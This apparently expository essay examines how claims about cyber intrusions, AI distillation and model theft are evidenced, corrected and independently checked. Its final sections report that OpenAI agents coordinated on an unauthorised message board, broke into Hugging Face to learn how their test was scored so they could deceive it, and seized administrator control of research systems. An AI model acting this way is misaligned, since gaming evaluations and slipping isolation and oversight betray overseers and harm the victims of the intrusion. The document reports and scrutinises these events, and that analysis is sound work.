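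IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that the incident Warner described happened in an authorised exercise, in which testers play attackers to find weaknesses. Warner told the story to argue for faster testing of AI models before release. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, quoted him accurately. But as the quotation spread on social media, people dropped the context and claimed that Mythos had breached the NSA's classified systems and that the NSA had confirmed it.

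Joshi corrected this himself on 21 June, ten days after Warner spoke. He confirmed the quotation but said it lacked crucial context. Mike Belshe, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, called the "NSA confirms" version false. The NSA had made no public statement.

The testers had permission, so this was not an intrusion, and the viral claim is unfounded. The claim about the model's abilities is still remarkable, but its only public source is a senator recounting what a general told him. No published test report shows how many systems "almost all" covers, or what access the testers gave the model at the start.

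The most quotable words in Warner's account leave out that the exercise was authorised. An official describing such a test can make it harder to mistake for an unauthorised intrusion by putting the permission and the result in the same clause, for example "testers we had hired got into most of our systems within hours".

### Illinois, Vermont and Microsoft

On 10 November 2011, an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had got into the control system of a water district near Springfield and burned out a pump. A consultant made the confidential report public a week later, and newspapers described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility. On 22 November, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

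Kim Zetter reported what had happened in Wired's *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (2011). Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system, logged in that June while on a family holiday in Russia because the district had asked him to look at some data. The log showed his username beside the Russian address. When the pump failed five months later, the centre connected the two events without telephoning him. It had evidence only of a login, which turned out to be authorised, but it claimed unauthorised access and harm. The correction came 12 days after the centre's report and five days after the report was published, and it left only the claim that the pump had failed.

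The Vermont case began with a list of suspicious internet addresses that American officials published on 29 December 2016 to help companies detect Russian hacking. The next day Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, found that one of its laptops had contacted an address on the list and alerted the federal authorities. That evening The Washington Post, relying on unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid. Vermont's governor publicly condemned Vladimir Putin.

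The utility replied that the laptop had no connection to the grid, and the Post corrected that point within hours. Three days after its first story, the newspaper reported that Russian government hackers did not appear to have targeted the utility. An employee had been checking his Yahoo email, and innocent traffic could also lead to the listed address. The officials erred by treating an alert as a confirmed intrusion, and the newspaper erred by publishing before the utility had given its account. The core of the story again proved unfounded, because the evidence did not support even the weakest claim in the table.

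Microsoft's case is different because the intrusion was real. In July 2023 the company disclosed that a Chinese group it calls Storm-0558 had read customers' email. TimesDaily's *Officials* reported that American officials described break-ins to unclassified government email at several agencies, including the State Department. The hackers had forged login credentials with a Microsoft signing key, and customers wanted to know how the hackers had obtained it.

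On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how hackers had stolen the key. It wrote that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of the key in a crash file, which staff later moved to a less protected network where the hackers had got into an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route and conceded that it had no logs to prove the theft, but it presented the key's presence in the file as fact. On 12 March 2024, six months later, it added that it had not found any crash file containing the key.

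Microsoft admitted the inaccuracy to a government review board in November 2023 but left its wrong account uncorrected in public for more than three months afterward. Nobody doubts that the hackers used the key to read email, but Microsoft's explanation of how the key leaked was inaccurate. The error mattered to customers because Microsoft had also announced that it had fixed the faults it blamed for the leak. If the key leaked some other way, those fixes may not have prevented it from happening again.

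### What a correction does to trust

People learn from a correction how much of the original claim still stands and how reliable its author is. They can infer the author's reliability by the same reasoning that applies to silence.

Suppose that half of all announcers are careful. They make a serious error in 10% of their announcements and correct 90% of those errors themselves. The other half are careless. They make a serious error in 50% of their announcements and correct 10% of those errors themselves. Outsiders expose half of the errors that announcers leave uncorrected.

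- Careful announcers correct themselves in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of their announcements, and careless ones in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. After a voluntary correction, the chance that the announcer is careful rises from 50% to 9 / (9 + 5) ≈ 64%.
- Outsiders expose careful announcers in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases, and careless ones in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 22.5%. After an exposure, the chance that the announcer is careful falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 22.5) ≈ 2%.

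The same error can therefore raise or ruin an announcer's reputation, depending on whether the announcer or someone else reports it. The gain from a voluntary correction depends on careless announcers rarely making one. If they corrected 20% of their errors, a voluntary correction would slightly lower the chance that the announcer is careful, to 47%, and exposure by someone else would still ruin the announcer's reputation.

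Speed matters because a quick correction is more likely to be voluntary. The Justice Department corrected itself within two days, gave a reason and kept its main claim. Its mistake should therefore reduce trust in the central allegation against QTFY only slightly, though people have good reason to check its next press release against the court documents. Microsoft's original theory was an understandable mistake because the company lacked the relevant logs, but Microsoft then waited months to correct it when it could have added one sentence to a web page. That delay should reduce trust in its later technical explanations much more than in its statement that an intrusion took place.

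A prompt and honest correction cannot keep a claim credible if its main point was wrong. The Post corrected its first error within hours, but readers still had no reason to believe an attack had happened. In that situation, whoever made the claim has to withdraw it and can at most preserve a reputation for admitting mistakes.

Research on organisations that report their own failures mostly supports this account. In an experiment described in *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005), participants found a company more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when someone else did. Scientists seem to react similarly in practice. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports that after a journal retracted an article, citations of its authors' earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. The loss disappeared when the authors had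 reported the error themselves. Those authors may have differed in other ways, such as by making more innocent mistakes, so self-reporting may not be the whole cause.

In Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), a lawyer revealed damaging facts about his own side to mock jurors before his opponent could. This stopped helping him when the opponent pointed out that it was a tactic. The result fits the fragile part of the calculation, because an admission is weak evidence of an announcer's character if dishonest announcers make the same admission when it suits them.

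*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that when news outlets corrected their stories, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. This does not contradict the other studies, because it compares readers who saw a correction with readers who saw none, whereas Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen compared admitting a problem with having it exposed by others. But it shows why an organisation that expects nobody to notice its error will be tempted to leave it uncorrected. The theft of a model is hard for outsiders to detect, so a developer that has described one wrongly may often expect the error to go unnoticed.

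People also often keep relying on information after it has been corrected. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

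Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of corrected misinformation and found that corrections reduce its influence without fully removing it. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when they were delayed, when the claim had been repeated many times, or when its source had seemed credible. A government announcement about foreign hackers can meet all three unfavourable conditions within a day.

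The experiments used short texts about fires, trials and companies, and none tested announcements about stolen AI models. Their results still point to a weakness in the Justice Department's correction, though it was prompt. The Justice Department withdrew the word "victims" but did not explain what had happened at each agency, although its own investigators had most of the information. It could have added one sentence saying that the hackers had entered the department that runs the three laboratories, NIH and the other HHS agency, but had failed to enter NASA and the Senate. Microsoft could not have given such an explanation because it did not know how the hackers had obtained its key, and it could only have told its customers this sooner.

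## Showing evidence without exposing its source

An accusation is more convincing when the accuser publishes its evidence, but a government that does so may lose an intelligence source. Officials who withhold evidence for this reason say they are protecting "sources and methods", meaning how they get their information. Companies face a smaller version of this problem, since a developer that explains exactly how it spotted fraudulent accounts also tells their operators what to change.

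### Forms of evidence

An accuser can offer as little as a bare assertion. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo on 23 April 2026 stating that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation of American models by foreign entities, mainly in China. The memo named no specific companies, according to Defense One (2026). Such a statement proves only that a government is willing to make the claim, since anyone can invent one. It usually reveals little about how the accuser knows, but it can still expose a source if only five people knew about the operation.

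*Technical indicators* are traces that others can look for, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints and fragments of code. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant published more than 3,000 of them with its report on a Chinese army unit that stole company secrets. A company that finds the same traces on its own network has good evidence that the intrusions are real. The traces are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because intruders can plant them. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their program resemble North Korean work. The security firm Kaspersky found that they had forged part of the file, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Publishing indicators also means the defender may lose track of the intruder, who can change servers and rewrite the program.

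*Joint statements with allies* show that several governments accept an accusation, but those governments may all be relying on the same evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and each ally would sign a true accusation 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. One signature raises the probability that the accusation is true to 75%. Three signatures based on separate evidence raise it to about 96%, but if the allies have all read the same file and would all make the same mistake, the probability stays at 75%. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A joint statement also takes time, and the accuser usually has to show its evidence to more people.

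*Matching findings by a private firm* show that someone with different records saw the same activity, as Lumen did with QTFY. The match is weaker evidence if the firm began with a government tip, or if it sells to that government and has copied its attribution. A government can wait for the firm to publish and then endorse the finding without revealing any of its own intelligence.

In *court filings*, named officials commit themselves to specific allegations. An FBI agent who swears to an affidavit can be prosecuted for lying, so making up a claim is riskier there than in a press release. But a judge who approves charges or a seizure normally hears only the government's side and needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so charges against someone who will never appear in court may go untested. If the defendant does appear, the government runs a much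 greater risk of having to reveal sensitive evidence, because the defence can demand it. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Concord Management, a Russian company, over interference in the 2016 election. Its lawyers unexpectedly came to court and asked for the government's files, and in 2020 the prosecutors dropped the case, partly to avoid exposing sensitive information.

### What scholars think an accuser owes

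In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The uncertainty is on three levels: how the intrusion worked, what the wider operation was, and who was responsible and why. An investigator may be almost certain about the first and still be guessing about the third. Rid and Buchanan also favour publishing more detail than intelligence services usually like, because outsiders can then find mistakes and defenders can protect themselves.

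A judgement that states its confidence is more honest than a flat accusation, but it is harder to refute, because an agency that called something "likely" can say that it was never certain. Outsiders can check whether the agency's "likely" claims turn out true about as often as they should only if they learn the truth in many cases, and they seldom do.

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets advise governments to weigh several things before publicly accusing an attacker: the quality of their intelligence, the geopolitical setting, their allies' positions, the law and what they intend to do afterwards. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and recommend keeping a consistent goal while judging the risks case by case. This is sensible advice for a government, but if politics helps determine which intrusions become public, the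 published ones give outsiders a poor picture of who attacks whom.

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), Kristen Eichensehr proposes that international law require any state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The state could still keep its most sensitive evidence secret, as long as what it published was enough for that checking. The requirement would not apply if the state stayed silent or complained in private.

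The main objection to Eichensehr's rule is that some true accusations rest entirely on a source that no government would give up. The victim could not make those accusations publicly, and a skilled intruder who left few traces would benefit. Britain and the United States have both said that international law imposes no duty to publish the evidence. Someone would also have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Eichensehr can reply that unsupported accusations already do damage, because they let any government blame a rival at will and make true warnings easier to dismiss. Her test seems more useful as a standard for readers than as a law that governments might accept. Readers can always ask what they could check in an accusation, and trust it less if they could check nothing.

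### How the public treats uncertain attribution

In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin tested how doubt affects public support for retaliation. Their survey experiment described an attack on the respondents' country and varied whether it was cyber or conventional, how much damage it did, when the public learned of it and how certain officials were about the culprit. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. It depended more on how covert the attack was, which includes how certain the attribution was.

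In *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to hypothetical attacks. Respondents supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, but the size of the effect depended on who the suspect was. They were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals.

Both experiments measured support for retaliation, which a respondent might oppose even while believing the accusation. The experiments still suggest that an official who wants a strong response has a reason to leave out the word "likely". They also suggest that an accuser can rely on weaker evidence if its public already distrusts the accused country, as when the American and Chinese governments accuse each other.

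### The distillation dispute

American accusations about distillation became much more detailed over 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributes more than 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, for less than 1%.

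Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, based on internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

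These are the right kinds of evidence for the claim, but Anthropic published only one approximate example of a prompt and no account records. It reported that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic therefore had to decide which exchanges belonged to a laboratory, and outsiders cannot check how it did so. It used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

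Other American companies gave partial corroboration that February. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to a House committee about continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil its models, and that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries. Each company has its own records, so their agreement is some evidence. But they all compete with the Chinese laboratories and would gain from restrictions on them.

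#### The advisory of 8 September

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went much further than the April memo, accusing six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It also listed which American models each company had used and which skills each had sought.

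The agencies wrote that this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as the American intelligence directive defines it, they meant a 55–80% probability. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. The advisory therefore does not support the claim that Beijing ordered them.

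Readers can check some of the details against public facts, and not all of them match. The agencies state that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve were publicly available. DeepSeek kept updating V3 into late 2025, so the agencies may have described real activity but given the wrong dates. Even if this is only a drafting error, readers can't tell which version of which model the accusation concerns.

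The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. In its V3 technical report, DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, but journalists and investors often repeated the number without that qualification. The agencies' criticism is fair as applied to how people used the figure, but DeepSeek had disclosed much of what it omitted.

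The advisory partly passes Eichensehr's test, although she wrote about accusations against states and the advisory's are mainly against companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's warning signs, such as accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Another AI provider could look for these patterns in its own traffic, but members of the public have no traffic to search, and the patterns alone do not identify the customer.

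#### What China disputes and what it defends

The Chinese government answered on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The agencies gave many details that can be checked but did not publish the records behind them, so Chen and Li overstate the case when they write that the advisory "provided no evidence". The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

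These replies mix a denial of facts with a defence of a practice. The American accusation is easier to judge one part at a time.

| American claim | China's public answer | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones | Defended as common practice | Published papers and patents |
| Laboratories used false accounts and resellers to get around restrictions | Covered only by the general denial | Little without account, payment and network records |
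| The outputs improved particular models | Moonshot denies it for Kimi K3 | Little without training records; tests of the models give hints |
| Distillation is the core of the companies' development | Progress credited to China's own work | Partly, by experiment and by watching what happens when access ends |
| The government probably knew | Covered only by the general denial | Almost nothing |

The first claim is well supported. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's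 alleged 150,000 exchanges, the smallest of Anthropic's figures, are 30 times as many as those answers, so even they could produce useful training data. The comparison does not show that DeepSeek used them that way.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that some Chinese researchers were also developing ways to hide evidence of copying. Its sources are public papers that a sceptic can read. These papers are evidence of research, but they do not show that any of the six companies opened a false account.

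The "common practice" defence is largely right about the technique. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two research models trained on data from OpenAI's GPT family. Elon Musk's xAI is a closer parallel because it is a commercial competitor. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI says Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Fudan's other example, the coding company Cursor's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is weaker because Cursor built on weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, so it had no need to distil anything or disguise its identity.

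None of this addresses the accusation about false accounts, which concerns how the companies got access. Chinese officials seem to have recognised the distinction in private. According to one American official who spoke to Reuters, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitment.

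The claim about the "core" of Chinese development is the weakest. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved a model.

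Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. If these developers depended on distillation, their next models should have been delayed. Zhipu's next model was behind schedule by late November, but the United States had just extended its chip controls to overseas data centres, and a source linked a possible further delay to those controls. The delay is therefore poor evidence that either the disruption or the chip controls caused it.

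The companies could make their claims easier to check without publishing customer data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could give an examiner samples of the suspicious accounts, mixed at random with ordinary ones, and see whether the examiner picked out the same accounts they did. Moonshot could let someone inspect the data it used for Kimi K3. Each side would risk being shown wrong, but a refusal would be weak evidence on its own because both have trade secrets to protect.

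### The National Time Service Center

China made a comparable accusation on 19 October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. Power grids, telecommunications and financial networks depend on accurate time. An intrusion there raises the same questions of evidence as an intrusion into an AI system.

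According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees. From April 2023, it said, the NSA used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and between August 2023 and June 2024 it deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to reach the high-precision timing system. The ministry alleged only an attempt on the timing system and did not say that anyone had changed the time.

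China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, supported the accusation with a technical report that named and described some of the tools. CNCERT found that one tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. It also linked the phone thefts to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky had described in 2023. Kaspersky's finding supports the claim that such a campaign existed, but it does not show that the time centre was among the victims, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

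The resemblance to DanderSpritz is also ambiguous. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked that platform in 2017, so outsiders can compare the code, but anyone can also imitate it. The ministry added that the attacks took place late at night in Beijing, which is daytime in Washington. Any intruder can choose those hours, and a Chinese official inventing the story would have chosen them too.

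Spying on foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, so the accusation is plausible even before one looks at the evidence. The agency would neither confirm nor deny it. The ministry had motives of its own, since it spoke eleven days before a meeting between the two countries' presidents. The American agencies likewise published their distillation advisory in the month of another such meeting. On the published evidence, an intrusion by somebody is reasonably likely, and the NSA is a credible suspect. Confidence in the attribution should stay moderate until independent analysts can study the files and logs from the centre, and the same standard should apply to the distillation advisory.

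### Two claims that reached a court

#### Sony

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal email. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlaps in internet addresses. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect sources and methods.

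Several security experts doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony, noting that hackers reuse one another's code and addresses. The security firm Norse suggested that a former Sony employee was involved. In January 2015 James Comey, the FBI's director, replied that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections and had exposed addresses that only North Korea used, but he did not publish the records. Later that month The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain both the government's confidence and its reluctance to give reasons.

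The public case became stronger over the next few years. In 2016 a group of security firms led by Novetta linked the Sony malware to a large family of tools that one group had used for years, which made it much less likely that a lone angry employee was responsible. In September 2018 the Justice Department published charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, with an FBI affidavit of about 180 pages. The investigators had examined some 1,000 email and social media accounts under about 100 search warrants. They connected accounts used to prepare the Sony attack to accounts Park used at work, and to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

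The sceptics of 2014 were right that the published evidence was thin, though they had little evidence for their own alternatives. The FBI's attribution has held up, and readers of the affidavit can follow the FBI's reasoning from one account to the next. But Park has never stood trial, and North Korea denied that he existed. No defence lawyer has cross-examined the agent who swore the affidavit, so the charges are a detailed and risky accusation by the government rather than a court's finding.

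#### Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, did go to trial. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing secrets about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models in its data centres. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. During this time he was negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

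In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, covering more than 2,000 pages of documents. The defence could challenge both the evidence and what it meant. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because Google had made them available to thousands of employees, but the jury unanimously rejected that argument.

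The verdict establishes more than the Sony charges do, but it concerns an insider who used his own access, so nobody had to trace an anonymous intruder across borders. The central evidence came from Google's records and Ding's own accounts, and prosecutors could show it to a jury without exposing an intelligence source. They could also arrest Ding, because he lived in California.

The verdict also does not show that China's government asked for the secrets or received them, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding's trial did not concern the copying of model weights, so the verdict is not proof that China has stolen a leading American model.

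The distillation claims would be harder to bring to trial. According to an article in Just Security, it is legally uncertain whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, and charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce. The article recommends starting with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. To add an organisation, the Commerce Department has to meet only a "reasonable cause to believe" standard, based on specific facts. The United States could therefore impose serious penalties on the Chinese laboratories without presenting its evidence to a jury.

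## Having a disclosure checked by outsiders

A developer or government that will not publish its evidence can show it to an outside examiner. Everyone else then has to trust the examiner instead of the developer or government. This helps only if the examiner could have found a mistake and was free to report it.

### What an outside check needs

An examiner needs access to the original records and some way to test whether they are complete, because a company that selects the records can influence the findings without altering any record.

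*Independence* depends largely on who appoints and pays the examiner. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from pay alone.

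A favourable report is stronger evidence when the examiner is free to publish criticism. Suppose outsiders see a 20% chance that a company's account is seriously wrong, and an examiner would notice the error 80% of the time. If the examiner publishes everything he finds, a report with no criticism lowers the chance to about 5%. If the company can remove any criticism, the report looks the same whether or not the account is wrong, so the chance stays at 20%.

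Finally, the examiner should state which questions the examination addressed, its dates and what it left out. Otherwise, readers may take a favourable answer to a narrow question as approval of the whole account.

### The Hugging Face reports

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for these tests because the victim, an outside team and the company whose agents carried it out all published accounts.

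| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 16 and 29 July | 21 July and 26 August | 26 August |
| Main records | Its own platform logs, and the agents' logs from an outside service | Its own systems, and files the agents had stored elsewhere | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |
| Independence | None: the victim's own account | None: the account of the agents' operator | No fee, but OpenAI invited the team and gave it about $400,000 of free model use |
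| Control of the text | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The team, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

#### How two sets of records matched

Hugging Face reported in its 16 July notice that autonomous AI agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It admitted it did not know which model powered the agents. The company had called in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, but no outsider had yet vouched for its account.

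Confirmation came from OpenAI, which operated the agents. According to its technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up an alert in its research systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

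The match is very strong evidence of who was responsible, because the two companies had collected their records separately and OpenAI had every reason to hope that they would not match. Few victims of an intrusion can expect such help, since a foreign intelligence service will not contact them to compare credentials.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. The admission was credible because it went against OpenAI's interest, but two of its details were later called into question. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Its August report dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice, and explains that the alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that the agents had wanted the answers to the cybersecurity test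 they were taking, but the outside team later disputed that motive.

Hugging Face also disclosed more than OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction on 29 July, while OpenAI had offered an update of seven bullet points. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation of its method. The company recovered the agents' actions from logs on a service they had used, then compared them with its own platform logs. Outsiders can follow that method and judge its weak points.

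#### What METR and Redwood could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

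The team's access was unusually good for outsiders, but it depended on OpenAI. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, and had to request each dataset. The first set held about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team complained that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The smaller set had led the team to mistake the name of a leading agent for the name of a project phase, an error it discovered only later.

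The team also tested whether the larger set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If agents missing from the set had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have had no matching transcript. The team concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good test of the transcripts, but it can't reveal messages missing from OpenAI's copy of the board.

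Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. A human investigator would have been disqualified for such a conflict of interest. They caught the agents making errors and warn that the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent under investigation. They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they checked samples by hand.

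#### Who decided what they could publish

METR took no payment, and the free model use covered the analysis itself, so money seems a minor concern. But Wijk and colleagues report a subtler pressure: they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Admitting the pressure makes them more believable, but it also shows that needing a company's goodwill to be invited back can affect an examiner's judgement.

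OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the *Brief independent investigation* except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the team to publishing thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. To protect readers, the team stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the team could have warned readers by changing or dropping that sentence. This is much better than a veto that readers can't detect. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the access that American air crash investigators have.

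#### What nobody outside has checked

The narrow scope is the more serious weakness. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's response. Confirming OpenAI's report was also out of scope, and the team did not see it before publication.

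OpenAI is therefore the only source for some of the most important claims. It concedes in its report that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June and that staff decided not to stop the test. This admission is embarrassing, so it is probably true. OpenAI also wrote that the incident had "no impact" on its customers' data, although by 19 July agents had gained administrator control over part of its research infrastructure. A company would want to say this whether or not it was true, so this claim most needed an independent check. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had retained the firm to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

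The outsiders improved the public account where they were allowed to look. They found that the agents had learned to produce the test's answers within hours, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, contrasts this with the common story of agents stealing answers. The finding rests on the agents' written reasoning, which neither Hugging Face nor the public could have obtained alone. All the accounts agree that the attack ended on 13 July.

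METR had asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Investigators with legal powers can also obtain information that a company does not offer to those it invites. If California's attorney general is right that OpenAI told his investigators of many more losses of control than it had told the public, a team limited to one incident had no way to discover the others.

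### The Cyber Safety Review Board

From 2022 to January 2025, the United States had a standing body for such checks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, modeling it loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Its members came from federal agencies and private companies.

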